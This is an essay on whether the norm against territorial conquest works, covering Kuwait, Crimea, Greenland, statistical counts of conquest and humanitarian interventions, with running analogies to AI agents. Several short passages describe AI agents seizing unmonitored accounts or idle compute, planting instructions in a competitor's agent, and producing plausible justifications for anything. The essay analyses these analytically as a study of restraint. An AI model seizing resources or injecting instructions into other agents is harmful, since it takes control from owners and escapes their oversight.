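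Trade gives a country access to resources that it would otherwise have to seize. In 1824 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, thought that newly independent Latin America would be "English" through commerce if Britain managed its affairs well. But trade has not always prevented war. Europe's economies traded heavily with each other in 1914, and Russia was selling Europe much of its gas when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

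Conquest may also have become less tempting because modern economies depend less on land than on skills, institutions and technology, which an army can't easily seize. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait fits this explanation because oil in the ground keeps its value no matter who controls the territory. Russia's war in Ukraine fits it poorly, since Russia has sacrificed far more for the ruined towns of the east than they could be worth economically. If this explanation is right, it offers little reassurance about AI. A trained model is both valuable and easy to take, because it stores the results of an enormous investment in files that a thief can copy.

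### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and announced its annexation six days later. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo within days of the invasion. It also declared the annexation void and, as Just Security recounts, called on all states to avoid any dealing that might imply recognition. In November it authorized member states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not leave by January 15, 1991. Twelve of the Council's fifteen members voted in favor, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. An American-led coalition began bombing in January and recaptured Kuwait in a ground offensive of about 100 hours.

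The Pentagon put the cost of the war at about $61 billion, of which other governments covered about $54 billion. Fewer than 400 American service members died, while estimates of Iraqi deaths are in the tens of thousands. Iraq later had to pay $52.4 billion in compensation, mostly out of its oil revenue, and did not finish paying until 2022.

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, Germany and others paid most of the United States' bill for the Gulf War, whereas a punisher in Axelrod's simulation gets no such help. Enforcement was easier, too, because the Soviet Union cooperated instead of using its Security Council veto, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saudi Arabia let the coalition use its territory. The United States also had an interest in keeping so much oil out of Saddam Hussein's hands, so the case cannot show that it would have fought solely to uphold the norm.

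### Crimea and Ukraine

In 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its soil. In 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea almost without firing a shot. Russia held a referendum there under occupation and annexed the peninsula that March. The seizure was close to a textbook fait accompli, because by the time other governments had agreed on a response, reversing it would have required a war. They instead refused to recognize the annexation and imposed limited sanctions, and Germany later supported a second gas pipeline from Russia.

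The response to the full-scale invasion of February 2022 was much stronger. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, restricted trade and sent weapons. The United States had provided about $66 billion in military aid by January 2025. But Russia could veto any Security Council action, so the question went to the General Assembly, which can condemn a violation but cannot order states to act.

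| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014, on Crimea | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| March 2022, on the invasion | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| October 2022, on the annexation of four more regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
| February 2025, on Ukraine's territorial integrity and a just peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |

The United States voted with Russia in February 2025. Many of the states that abstained over the years did not defend conquest. Hakimi describes the majority's message as compromised, in that Russia's conduct might be wrong but upholding the norm was not worth the effort. Goettlich reads the same states more charitably because, although some claimed a right to stay neutral or blamed NATO's expansion, they generally did not attack the principle of territorial integrity. Russia has not persuaded them to drop the matter. When it proposed taking the occupied territories off the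 General Assembly's agenda in September 2026, no other member of the committee in charge voted for the proposal, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Россия провалила голосование в ООН по вопросу о оккупации украинских территорий* (2026).

Russia's punishment has been severe but has not reversed its seizure of Ukrainian land. *Putin's Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 1.4 million Russian casualties through June 2026, including up to 450,000 deaths. Russia's central bank expects the economy to grow by less than 1% this year. *Zelensky Says He Is Making a 'Very Big Compromise' to Putin* (Cook, 2026) reports that Russia still controlled about a fifth of Ukraine in late November. Peace talks had by then made no concrete progress toward ending the war.

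Recognition is one of the main issues in dispute between Russia and Ukraine. Russia claims all of Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, including parts it has failed to conquer, and it demanded formal recognition of its annexations in a memorandum of June 2025. President Zelensky is willing to freeze the war along the current front line, but his government refuses to give Russia title to the territory behind it. In November 2026 American negotiators proposed redrawing the boundaries of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could claim to have captured both in full. Ukraine rejected this, according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026), which relays a report in *The Telegraph*. Russia keeps asking for recognition, so non-recognition evidently withholds something it wants, but this hasn't been enough to make it leave.

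American help also gives the United States power over Ukraine. Ukrainian officials worry that if they refuse a deal, Washington could restrict the satellite communications and missile warnings on which their defense depends. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), citing *The Economist*, describes an American plan from October that would ease sanctions on Russia in return for peace. Third-party enforcement can therefore end in a settlement that suits the enforcer better than the victim, and a company that relied on a larger one to defend its AI systems would face the same risk.

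Non-recognition would also work better for some AI assets than for others. A conqueror needs other governments, banks and buyers to accept its title before it can get the full value of the land. A cloud account or a website's domain name is similar, because a provider can refuse to serve whoever seized it. But a thief can run a stolen copy of a model in private on its own machines, without anyone's acceptance.

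### Recognition as a favor, and the claims on Greenland

The ban on recognizing conquests weakens when a powerful state makes exceptions for its friends. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its law there in 1981. The Security Council, with American support, declared the extension null and void. In 2019 President Trump recognized Israeli sovereignty over the area. The next year he recognized Morocco's claim to Western Sahara, most of which Morocco had held by force for decades, as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel. Both decisions gave other governments reason to think that the United States might recognize their own seizures if they waited long enough and had something to offer.

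The United States became the claimant in the case of Greenland, a self-governing territory within the Kingdom of Denmark. Trump had wanted to acquire the island since his first term, and in 2025 he refused to rule out military or economic pressure. In early 2026 he told reporters that "one way or the other, we're going to have Greenland". The recent American attack on Venezuela made such remarks harder to dismiss. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) recounts that he also threatened tariffs on European allies until the island came under American control, and suggested that the United States might leave NATO.

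European governments responded with statements about territorial integrity, and several sent small contingents to Greenland, officially for an exercise. These troops could not have stopped an American landing, but an attack would probably have drawn their countries into the conflict. On January 21, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said that he would not use force. The essay in Just Security leaves open whether the reaction abroad caused the change.

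After months of quiet negotiation, the three governments signed a treaty in September. The *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, published by the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reaffirms "the sovereignty and territorial integrity of the Kingdom of Denmark". It allows the United States to expand its existing base, open new defense areas at two named sites and propose others. If officials cannot agree on the details of a further site within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers. According to Percival's *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (2026), Washington also gets a say over sensitive foreign investments, the agreement has no expiry date, and an independent Greenland would have to stay in NATO and take over the obligations. Greenland's parliament approved the treaty without opposition in November, and Denmark's approved it by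 109 votes to 0, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026).

One can read this as a success for the norm, since the United States had demanded the island and ended up without it. It had already held broad military rights there since 1951, so some of the concessions were small. But the norm covers threats as well as attacks, and Just Security's essay argued in January that the threats were already unlawful. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat of force is void. That rule would probably have voided an agreement to hand over Greenland under threat. It applies less clearly to a defense agreement that was reached eight months after Trump disavowed force and that all three governments defend. Still, Denmark gave a permanent say in some of Greenland's affairs to an ally that had threatened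 to take the island. *Danish MPs approve Greenland security pact with US* (Bryant, 2026) reports the Danish foreign minister's view that the deal removed all uncertainty over the territory but that trust in the United States needs rebuilding.

A rule against taking can thus push a strong party to demand access instead. For AI systems, most of the value of owning data or computing power is often access to it, so a norm that prevented seizure but allowed extorting access would give them little protection.

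### What a violator's excuses prove

Few modern conquerors admit to conquest. Iraq first said it had entered Kuwait at the invitation of local revolutionaries. Russia invoked self-defense, the self-determination of people in eastern Ukraine, and referendums it had organized. Finnemore and Sikkink would count such explanations as evidence of a norm.

But states made excuses for conquest long before it was banned. Frederick the Great used a bogus inheritance claim to justify taking Silesia in 1740, and Bismarck made sure that France attacked first before he annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871. Goettlich uses such cases to argue that power never operated entirely without rules. They also show that an excuse proves only that some audience, possibly the government's own citizens, expects a justification, not that there is a universal norm against conquest.

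It is better to judge the excuse by what it would rule out. In a 2022 article, Brunk and Hakimi argued that Russia's position has no limiting principle and would license force wherever people resent the borders they inherited. Goettlich replies that the position does have limits in the form Russia's foreign minister presents to other governments. An argument from self-determination would be hard to use against Mongolia, where few Russians live. This seems right, but a principle that allowed force against every neighbor with a large Russian minority would still leave many borders in doubt.

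When a violator changes its conduct to fit the rule, that is also evidence that the rule has some influence. Japan set up a nominally independent state in Manchuria instead of annexing it, and the United States occupied Iraq in 2003 without moving its borders. The norm did not stop either invasion, but it may have affected what the invader did with the land. For AI agents, such changes in conduct would be better evidence that a norm restrains them than their explanations would be, because a language model can easily produce a plausible justification for almost anything.

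A state's silence about territorial integrity may be more worrying than a bad excuse for violating it. In 2025 Goettlich observed that almost all states, including Russia and Iran, still routinely endorsed territorial integrity, and that the United States under Trump was the only major state that did not refer to it as a general principle. A year later, the United States signed the Greenland agreement, which uses the phrase. But the agreement applies it only to one kingdom, and also gives the United States new military rights.

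## Counts of conquest attempts: did the norm work?

Kuwait and Crimea are well known because they were large and other governments reacted strongly, so judging the ban on conquest by such cases would miss less prominent ones. Several political scientists have therefore tried to list every conquest attempt over a century or more and compare the years before 1945 with the years since. Most find that states now rarely annex other states entirely. They disagree about whether the territorial integrity norm is the reason, partly because they count different things.

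### Unsuccessful wars and dead states

Zacher measured what share of conflicts over territory ended with land changing hands. He reported a fall from 80% in the century before the First World War to 30% after 1945. This success rate doesn't measure the number of attempts, so it can fall even while the number of conquests rises. For example, twelve successes in forty attempts is a rate of only 30%, but it is more conquests than eight successes in ten. A list of armed conflicts may also leave out land that one state took without a fight because nobody was there to defend it.

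Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do, according to *State Death*, by the political scientist Fazal. Some joined a larger state by treaty, as Bavaria joined the German Empire, while others were eliminated by force. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By this definition Mexico survived the war of 1846–1848, although it lost about half its territory to the United States.

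Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Only a handful died violently between 1945 and 2022. At the earlier pace, about 25 states would have died in that period, and many more if the risk to each state had stayed the same, because there are now about three times as many states. Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced.

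The same event can count as a state death but not a conquest, or the reverse. The American occupation of Iraq in 2003 was a violent state death in Fazal's sense, but the United States took no land. Russia's annexation of Crimea was a conquest that Ukraine survived.

The results also depend on which places count as states. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took this as recognition, but Britain never opened diplomatic missions there and later conquered them. A researcher who requires diplomatic missions would leave these places out and would not count their conquests as state deaths. The nineteenth century would then look safer than it was, and the improvement after 1945 would look smaller.

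### Small seizures continued

In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) counted both successful and failed conquest attempts, including attempts to take only part of a state. Attempts to conquer entire states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognized. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and then tried to avoid a war.

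China's occupation of Mischief Reef, in the South China Sea, shows how quietly a state can take territory. In 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on the uninhabited reef, which both countries claimed. The Philippines protested but did not try to retake it, and China has since turned it into an artificial island with a runway.

Altman's earlier article, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), counts 105 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2015, and only 12 cases in which a state handed over land under a public threat. Subtracting the cases since 1945 from these totals gives the following split.

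| Period | Seizures by fait accompli | Cessions under public threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 to 1945 | 30 | 11 |
| Since 1945 | 75 | 1 |

States used to gain territory through open threats about once for every three times they seized it, but such gains have almost stopped. The count may exaggerate this decline because it covers only public threats, and a government that gives in has reason to keep the threat secret. It would also miss cases in which a threatened state gives up something other than land, as Denmark did when it granted the United States more military access to Greenland.

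Seizures by fait accompli, however, continued at roughly one a year, with 30 in the first period and 75 in the second. Because the number of states grew so much, the rate per state fell by more than half. Whether this is a success for the norm depends on whether the concern is the risk to a single state, which fell, or how often the world has to deal with a seizure, which stayed about the same.

Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024. He traces many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where he was once a fellow.

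The Falklands War began with a fait accompli. In 1982 the islands had about 1,800 inhabitants and a few dozen British marines. The Argentine government expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, so it ordered its landing force to avoid killing any of them, and the force succeeded. Britain sent a fleet instead, and about 900 people died. A state that attempts a fait accompli can misjudge how the victim will respond, so a norm that drives states from open invasion to small seizures does not remove the danger of war.

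### A rule against taking land or against starting wars?

Altman argues that his data undermine most of the evidence that the territorial integrity norm suppressed conquest. If states held back because they had come to believe that taking land is wrong, they should have become less willing to take any land, even where the risk was low. If they mainly feared war, they should have stopped the dangerous seizures and continued the safe ones.

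Altman found that challengers increasingly chose places with few people and no garrison, and that seizures of such places did not decline. A garrison matters even if it is too small to win, because an attacker has to kill or capture its soldiers, and the victim's government will find that hard to ignore. Altman concludes that states are constrained from aggression likely to cause war but remain fairly free to take land when they can do it safely. In his view, conquest changed because war declined, rather than the reverse.

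Defenders of the norm can point out that counts of attempts ignore what was at stake, since an attempt to seize a reef counts the same as an attempt to seize a province. *The Economist* notes that in Altman's own data, violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none if one excludes small islands and unpopulated areas. It also reports that in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940, conquest gave perhaps 1% of the world's population new rulers. That was between 12 and 23 million people per decade, and the same share today would be about 80 million.

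This reply shows that the change was important, but not that the norm caused it, because fear of war would also protect places where many people live. The safe seizures are the better test because the two explanations predict different things about them, and Altman has the stronger case there.

However, the fear of war may itself depend partly on the norm. A seizure is dangerous if the victim will fight or other states will help it, and they may be more willing to do so if they believe the seizure is wrong. Britain spent far more on retaking the Falklands than the islands were worth economically, partly to establish that aggression should not be rewarded. An invader that fears such a response is responding to the norm indirectly, even if it has no moral objection to conquest.

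Many seizures are also of land whose ownership is already disputed. Argentina had claimed the Falklands since the nineteenth century, and China claims most of the South China Sea. A government that takes such a place can say it is recovering its own territory. The norm may have led states to limit themselves to places where they can make that argument. But states also dispute land because they want it, so the same pattern could arise without any norm. Crimea does not fit this pattern, because Russia had accepted in treaties that it was Ukrainian.

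*The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney 2024) offers an explanation between these positions. Conquests have become rarer, but so have declarations of war and peace treaties. A rule about territory does not explain why governments would stop declaring war. The illegitimacy of war itself would better explain all three changes, because it gives governments reason to avoid calling a conflict a war, to present opponents with a fait accompli, and to refuse legal recognition to whatever the winner gains. O'Mahoney and Altman both see the constraint as falling mainly on war, but O'Mahoney attributes it to legitimacy, while Altman's data fit equally well with governments wanting to avoid the damage.

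The difference affects what a non-interference norm could be expected to prevent among AI systems. If Altman is right, powerful parties would avoid attacks that are likely to bring retaliation, such as disabling a competitor's data center. They would still take things that nobody is watching, such as an abandoned account or idle computing time on a poorly monitored server. Owners could reduce this by monitoring even their less valuable systems, which, like posting a small garrison, would keep anyone from taking them unnoticed.

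Small seizures might also be tolerable if they don't lead to large ones. Fazal warned in 2022 that accepting a limited violation could do more long-term damage to the norm than rejecting a major one, and she thought it likely that the weak response to Crimea had encouraged Putin. But this erosion doesn't seem to be automatic. By Altman's count, states made dozens of small seizures after 1945, many of them successful, yet attempts on whole countries remained rare for decades. Perhaps other governments didn't see the seizure of an uninhabited island as a precedent for taking a neighbor's capital. Crimea was much larger and had about two million inhabitants, so accepting its loss may have set more of a precedent.

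### Why states take such small places

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, examined conquest attempts since 1945 and found that the land's material value and its ethnic ties to the attacker largely fail to explain them. They argue that actors often seize territory to be seen doing so. Many of these actors are military officers who want a promotion or political office, and such attempts are more likely where the armed forces have a lot of political power.

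Argentina had an unpopular military government when it invaded the Falklands in 1982. Japan's seizure of Manchuria, which falls outside the period Altman and Lee studied, is an even clearer example of officers acting for themselves. In 1931 Japanese officers blew up a section of a Japanese-owned railway, blamed China and began the occupation without permission from their government, which then accepted what they had done.

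This finding makes deterrence harder, because the penalty falls on the country while the reward goes to the officer. A general may still gain from a conquest even when sanctions make it a net loss for the state. A company with AI agents could have the same problem. If it rewards a sales team for the customers its agent wins and never checks how the agent won them, the team may tolerate intrusions that hurt the company as a whole. A penalty on the company would help only if the company passed it on to the people who configure the agent.

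The finding is also some evidence against theories that attribute the decline of conquest to the falling economic value of land. Those theories may explain why states stopped trying to take rich provinces, but they account less well for the seizures that still happen, since many of the places seized never had much economic value.

### Treaties and the survival of weak states

Counting treaties measures the norm more directly than comparing the years before and after 1945. Paul Hensel and his colleagues have done this for many years, using lists of territorial claims, cases where a government officially demands land that another state holds. Such lists have an advantage over lists of attacks because they include disputes in which nobody used force. *Territorial Integrity Treaties, Uti Possidetis, and Armed Conflict over Territory*, a draft that grew out of conference papers in 2003 and 2004,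 already observed that successful conquest had become much less frequent while attempts remained numerous.

Hensel and Frederick later found that promises ruling out only violent gains went together with more territorial claims, but the reason is unclear. A ban on violence alone may imply that a government can pursue its neighbor's land by other means. Alternatively, governments that still hope to gain land may prefer the narrower promise because it leaves those other means open. In that case the treaty's wording reflects their intentions and does little to change them.

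An AI developer's promises would raise the same question. A developer that promises never to break into competitors' systems might still try to gain control of them in some other way, for instance by buying up the services they depend on. A broader promise would cover more of these methods, but a developer that planned to use them would be less likely to make it.

A norm against conquest ought to be especially valuable to weak states, which can do little to defend themselves. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of a book that covers only the developing world, Douglas Lemke tested whether the norm has protected them. He compared sovereign states with "territorial contenders", which, according to Gleditsch's review of the book, include unrecognized governments that control territory, such as Somaliland, and rebels who can keep a government out of part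 of its country. Lemke found that death became less likely after 1945 for the contenders but not for the sovereign states. The earlier finding that states became safer did not hold once he left out the developed world.

This is nearly the opposite of what the norm should produce, since the norm protects recognized states and gives contenders no rights. Part of the explanation may be that Lemke defines death unusually broadly, including cases in which a territorial contender replaces the government. A state can therefore die when rebels win a civil war, even if its borders never move. A ban on conquest by other states does not forbid that, and civil wars were common in the developing world after 1945. There are also few sovereign states to compare in Africa and much of Asia in the earlier period, because European powers had colonized most of the land.

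Still, Lemke's result weakens the usual argument for the norm. If the improvement was mainly among developed countries, wealth, nuclear weapons and American alliances could explain it about as well as the norm does, since they are concentrated there. The safety of contenders also needs an explanation other than rights under the norm. Lemke considers trade, international organizations and superpower support during the Cold War, any of which might have protected an unrecognized government.

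### Why the counts cannot isolate the norm

Most of these comparisons use time as a proxy for the norm, so they cannot separate its effect from those of the trade, alliances and nuclear weapons that spread in the same years. Counting treaties instead helps only a little, because treaties accumulated over the same decades. Researchers can control for each factor in a statistical model, but when they all rise together, the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

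Borders also become more stable with age. People on both sides learn which laws apply to them, businesses invest, and governments build customs posts and stop claiming the other side's land on their maps. New territorial disputes are very rare between neighbors that have gone two decades without one. The norm could have started this process by keeping borders in place long enough for people to get used to them, but a border settled for other reasons would become stable in much the same way.

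Large conquests are so rare that chance can explain part of the pattern. By the Correlates of War data, a widely used academic record of wars, *The Economist* found no large conquest between the late 1970s and the seizure of Crimea in 2014, a gap of about 35 years. Suppose that large conquests happen independently of each other at an average rate of one every *T* years. The probability of a gap of at least 35 years from any given starting point is then

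*e*^(−35/*T*).

If *T* is 10, the probability is about 3%, so the gap would be good evidence that the rate had fallen below one per decade. If *T* is 20, the probability is about 17%, so the gap is not very surprising. Conquests before 1945 also clustered around the world wars, and clustering makes long quiet periods more likely. A few violent years are equally weak evidence that the norm has collapsed. In *Conquests Are Back*, Fazal (2025) argues that the norm is crumbling. She may be right, but there have been too few large violations to establish a new trend, so the best evidence would be how governments respond to the recent ones.

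Researchers also cannot count the conquests that governments considered and rejected. A state that has not attacked its neighbor may respect the neighbor's rights, fear its army or have no use for its land. Internal government documents could help distinguish these motives, but they are usually secret for decades and cover only some cases.

Researchers could avoid several of these difficulties with AI agents. They could log every attempt to open a forbidden file, including blocked ones, and run the same agent many times with and without a rule against interference. This works for single agents in a controlled environment, but a comparable test of the companies and governments behind them would be much harder because there are few of them and the same events affect them all.

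### Regime change instead of annexation

A fall in conquest also means less if states found another way to control other countries. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 to keep it in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and installed a friendlier government. It claimed no Hungarian land. Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978, though it claimed some disputed islands. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq without changing their borders. Fazal considers the lack of territorial aims an important difference between these invasions and conquest, but not one that makes them better or worse.

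It is less certain that the norm caused this shift. Great powers installed governments abroad long before 1945, as France did when it put an Austrian archduke on the throne of Mexico in 1864. Proving substitution would require finding invaders that installed a new government because the norm kept them from annexing the country. The Soviet Union had other reasons not to annex Hungary, where it would have had to govern millions of hostile people directly. Fazal notes that about half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, often because of nationalist resistance. Even an invader that cares nothing about norms can find it easier to control a country through a friendly local government.

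The norm may also have harmed people living within the borders it protected. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that secure borders freed leaders of weak states from having to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself in part because he did not need a strong army against his neighbors. Fazal also cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who connects the norm to seemingly endless civil wars. Governments that could no longer settle a conflict by taking territory instead intervened in their neighbors' civil wars to keep those neighbors weak, as South Africa did in Angola in the 1980s.

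In her 2022 essay, Fazal applied the distinction to Ukraine. If Russia had replaced President Zelensky with a puppet and left the country's borders alone, it would have done grave harm to Ukrainians without challenging the norm against conquest. AI systems make it even easier to gain control without taking ownership. An agent that plants instructions in a competitor's agent can make that agent work for someone else, while every file, account and server stays in its owner's name. A rule that forbade only taking ownership would not cover this, and a count of stolen accounts would not include it.

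## Case studies of intervention: what exceptions do to the rule

A rule against interference protects whoever controls a territory, including a government that is murdering the people there. Few people think outsiders should always stand by when that happens. But someone has to decide when an exception applies, and the states able to use it are mostly strong ones with interests of their own. Governments have handled this problem differently from one crisis to the next, and none of their solutions has worked well for long.

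### What the Court ruled out in 1986

The Nicaragua judgment is a strict starting point because it bans coercing a state over matters that state may decide freely. The International Court of Justice counted support for armed rebels as coercion and found that states had not accepted a general right to help an opposition abroad whose cause seemed especially worthy. Governments had often backed rebels, but they had not claimed a legal right to do so. Even the United States had relied in law only on collective self-defense, the right to help a state under armed attack.

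The US Congress had offered other reasons in 1985, when it accused Nicaragua's government of violating human rights, moving toward totalitarian rule and breaking its commitments, including a pledge of free elections. The Court replied that a state can bind itself to hold elections, but that Nicaragua had made only a political pledge to the Organization of American States. Even if the pledge had been legally binding, only that organization could have monitored it, and breaking it would not have justified force by anyone. On human rights, the Court found that mining ports, destroying oil installations and arming the contras did not fit a strictly humanitarian aim. It allowed humanitarian aid, provided that the aid went to everyone in need and not just to one side.

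Whether a government has done wrong is therefore a separate question from whether a particular outsider may respond. The judges were not considering a case of genocide, though, and their position became much harder to defend eight years later.

### Rwanda: permission without a rescuer

In April 1994, after someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, extremists began killing members of the Tutsi minority and moderate politicians. ReliefWeb's *Voicing "deep remorse" over UN's failure to halt Rwanda genocide* puts the number of dead at 800,000. The non-intervention rule had little to do with the failure to stop the killing, although people often cite Rwanda as an example of the harm non-intervention does. The United Nations already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country with the government's consent, and the Security Council could have authorized force at any time.

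The UN also had a warning in January, when the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York that an informant had described a plan to exterminate Tutsi and a cache of at least 135 weapons. Headquarters decided that his mandate did not allow a raid and told him to take the matter to Rwanda's president, on the assumption that the president knew nothing about it. The UN's independent inquiry (conclusions on ReliefWeb) found that nobody informed the Security Council as a whole.

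Once the killing started, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its troops and campaigned for the whole force to leave, and on April 21 the Security Council cut the force to a minimum. On May 3 a UN official reported that no delegation supported enforcement action and that all wanted any step to have the consent of both Rwandan parties. One of those parties was organizing the massacre, and its government held a seat on the Council that year. Some states avoided the word "genocide" because it would have increased the pressure on them to act.

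In the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), the inquiry's chairman, Ingvar Carlsson, blamed a lack of resources and commitment. The difficulty is the same as in Axelrod's simulation, because everyone would have preferred the killing to stop, but whoever sent soldiers would have borne the losses alone.

### Kosovo: rescuers without permission

Five years later some states were willing to act but could not get approval. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia with a large ethnic Albanian majority. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had taken away the province's self-government and most of the Albanians' public jobs. In 1998 Serbian forces fighting the rebels of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) killed several hundred civilians. NATO threatened to bomb unless Milošević accepted an American-drafted peace agreement, and it began bombing in March 1999. It did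 not ask for authorization from the Security Council, where Russia and China would have vetoed it.

At first, the campaign made things much worse for the people it was supposed to help. According to Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, Serbian forces expelled 850,000 Albanians within weeks and killed about ten thousand, while the bombs killed hundreds of civilians. Milošević gave in after 11 weeks. The refugees returned, and vengeful Albanians drove out most of the province's Serbs.

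Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn it and lost by 12 votes to 3. In 2000 an independent commission chaired by the judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". The Council had not approved it, which made it illegal, but the commission thought it was justified because diplomacy had failed and there was no other way to free most Kosovars from oppression.

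That judgment would be a poor rule for future wars, though it may be fair for this one, because every intervener can decide that its own cause is legitimate. At the time, UN secretary-general Kofi Annan feared a precedent with no clear criterion for who might invoke it and when, as Elden recounts in *Contingent Sovereignty, Territorial Integrity and the Sanctity of Borders*. But Annan was just as unwilling to accept another Rwanda, and he insisted that sovereignty was never meant to shield massacres.

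The philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known argument for rescue in *Just and Unjust Wars*, which Elden also discusses. Walzer thinks that even arbitrary borders deserve respect because they give people some safety and let them run their own communities. A government that enslaves or massacres those people destroys what its sovereignty exists to protect, so stopping it serves the purpose of the non-interference rule. This seems right, but it does not settle who may declare that a massacre is under way. Walzer would also allow outsiders to assist secessionists who truly represent their people, a condition that is much easier to claim in bad faith.

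### The responsibility to protect, and Libya

After Kosovo, a commission set up by the Canadian government proposed treating sovereignty as a responsibility. Under its proposal, a state must protect its own population, and if it cannot or will not, the duty passes to other states. At a UN summit in 2005, governments adopted a narrower version, known as the responsibility to protect. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Where peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly" failing to protect its people, states declare themselves "prepared to take collective action", but only through the Security Council and case by case.

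The Toda Peace Institute's *Reflections on R2P as a New Normative Settling Point* describes this compromise as a balance between the world's indifference to Rwanda and NATO's unilateral war over Kosovo. In practice it favored caution. The bombing of Kosovo would still have been unlawful under it, and no state would have been obliged to intervene in Rwanda. The summit also left out the commission's detailed criteria for using force and its appeal to the permanent members to withhold their vetoes.

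Libya was the first major test. In March 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's army was advancing on Benghazi, the center of an uprising against him, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. On March 17 the Security Council authorized "all necessary means" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favor, and Russia, China, India, Brazil and Germany abstained. The New Lines Institute's *The Responsibility to Protect and the New Moral Minimum* calls the operation more preventive than reactive, because no massacre of the size that would usually justify a rescue had yet taken place.

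NATO stopped the advance within days and then kept bombing until the rebels had won. Gaddafi died in rebel hands in October. Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign* reports that a British parliamentary committee later found that a limited intervention to protect civilians had become an "opportunist policy of regime change". The Nation's *The UK's Devastating New Report on NATO's Regime-Change War in Libya* adds that the committee believed the government had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated. Britain's military chief at the time told the committee that the aim of protecting civilians "morphed almost ineluctably" into regime change.

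He may have been describing a real difficulty rather than making an excuse. A city is hard to protect while the ruler threatening it remains in power. But the Council had not approved Gaddafi's removal, and those who abstained could reasonably feel that NATO had used their abstention for another purpose. Kuperman argues that the intervention also failed by its own standard. In the Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* (2013), he estimates that it made the war about six times longer. His argument depends on the untestable belief that Gaddafi would have won quickly and spared civilians afterwards.

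### The votes on Syria

On October 4, 2011, while fighting continued in Libya, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that threatened the Syrian government with sanctions over its violent crackdown on protesters. Russian President Dmitry Medvedev explained that the resolution's sponsors had refused to add a sentence excluding foreign military interference. According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011), he took the refusal to mean that they might repeat "the Libyan scenario".

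Russia had other motives as well. Syria bought Russian weapons and let the Russian navy use a port. But Oliphant (2011), in *Kremlin Not Hardening Policy With Syria Veto*, points out that Russia had still cooperated elsewhere, supporting new sanctions on Iran and letting the Libya resolution pass.

The votes of countries with less at stake in Syria are better evidence of how the Libya intervention affected other governments. South Africa had voted for the Libya resolution, but in October 2011 it abstained on Syria and warned of a hidden agenda of regime change. India and Brazil abstained too. In February 2012 the sponsors tried again with a text stating that it authorized no military measures. India and South Africa voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. So the Libya intervention probably did make some governments more suspicious, and a clear limit on force was enough to win their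 votes. It was not enough for Russia, which went on to veto more than a dozen resolutions on Syria.

In November 2011, Brazil proposed a remedy it called "responsibility while protecting", under which the Security Council would monitor how states used a mandate after granting it. The Libya resolution had no expiry date, so ending it would have taken a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. If a mandate lapsed unless the Council renewed it, skeptical permanent members could end it by vetoing the renewal.

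### Does the hope of rescue encourage rebellion?

Kuperman objects more basically that the prospect of humanitarian intervention may cause some of the violence it is meant to stop. He compares this to moral hazard in insurance, where someone who has insured a car against theft may park it in a riskier place. A minority that hopes for foreign help may start a rebellion it could not win alone. The government then retaliates against civilians, and the help arrives too late for many of them.

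Suppose a minority values independence at 10 and expects to lose 6 through retaliation. With a 10% chance of winning, rebellion is worth 1 − 6 = −5. If likely foreign help raises the chance to 80%, rebellion is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the minority rebels.

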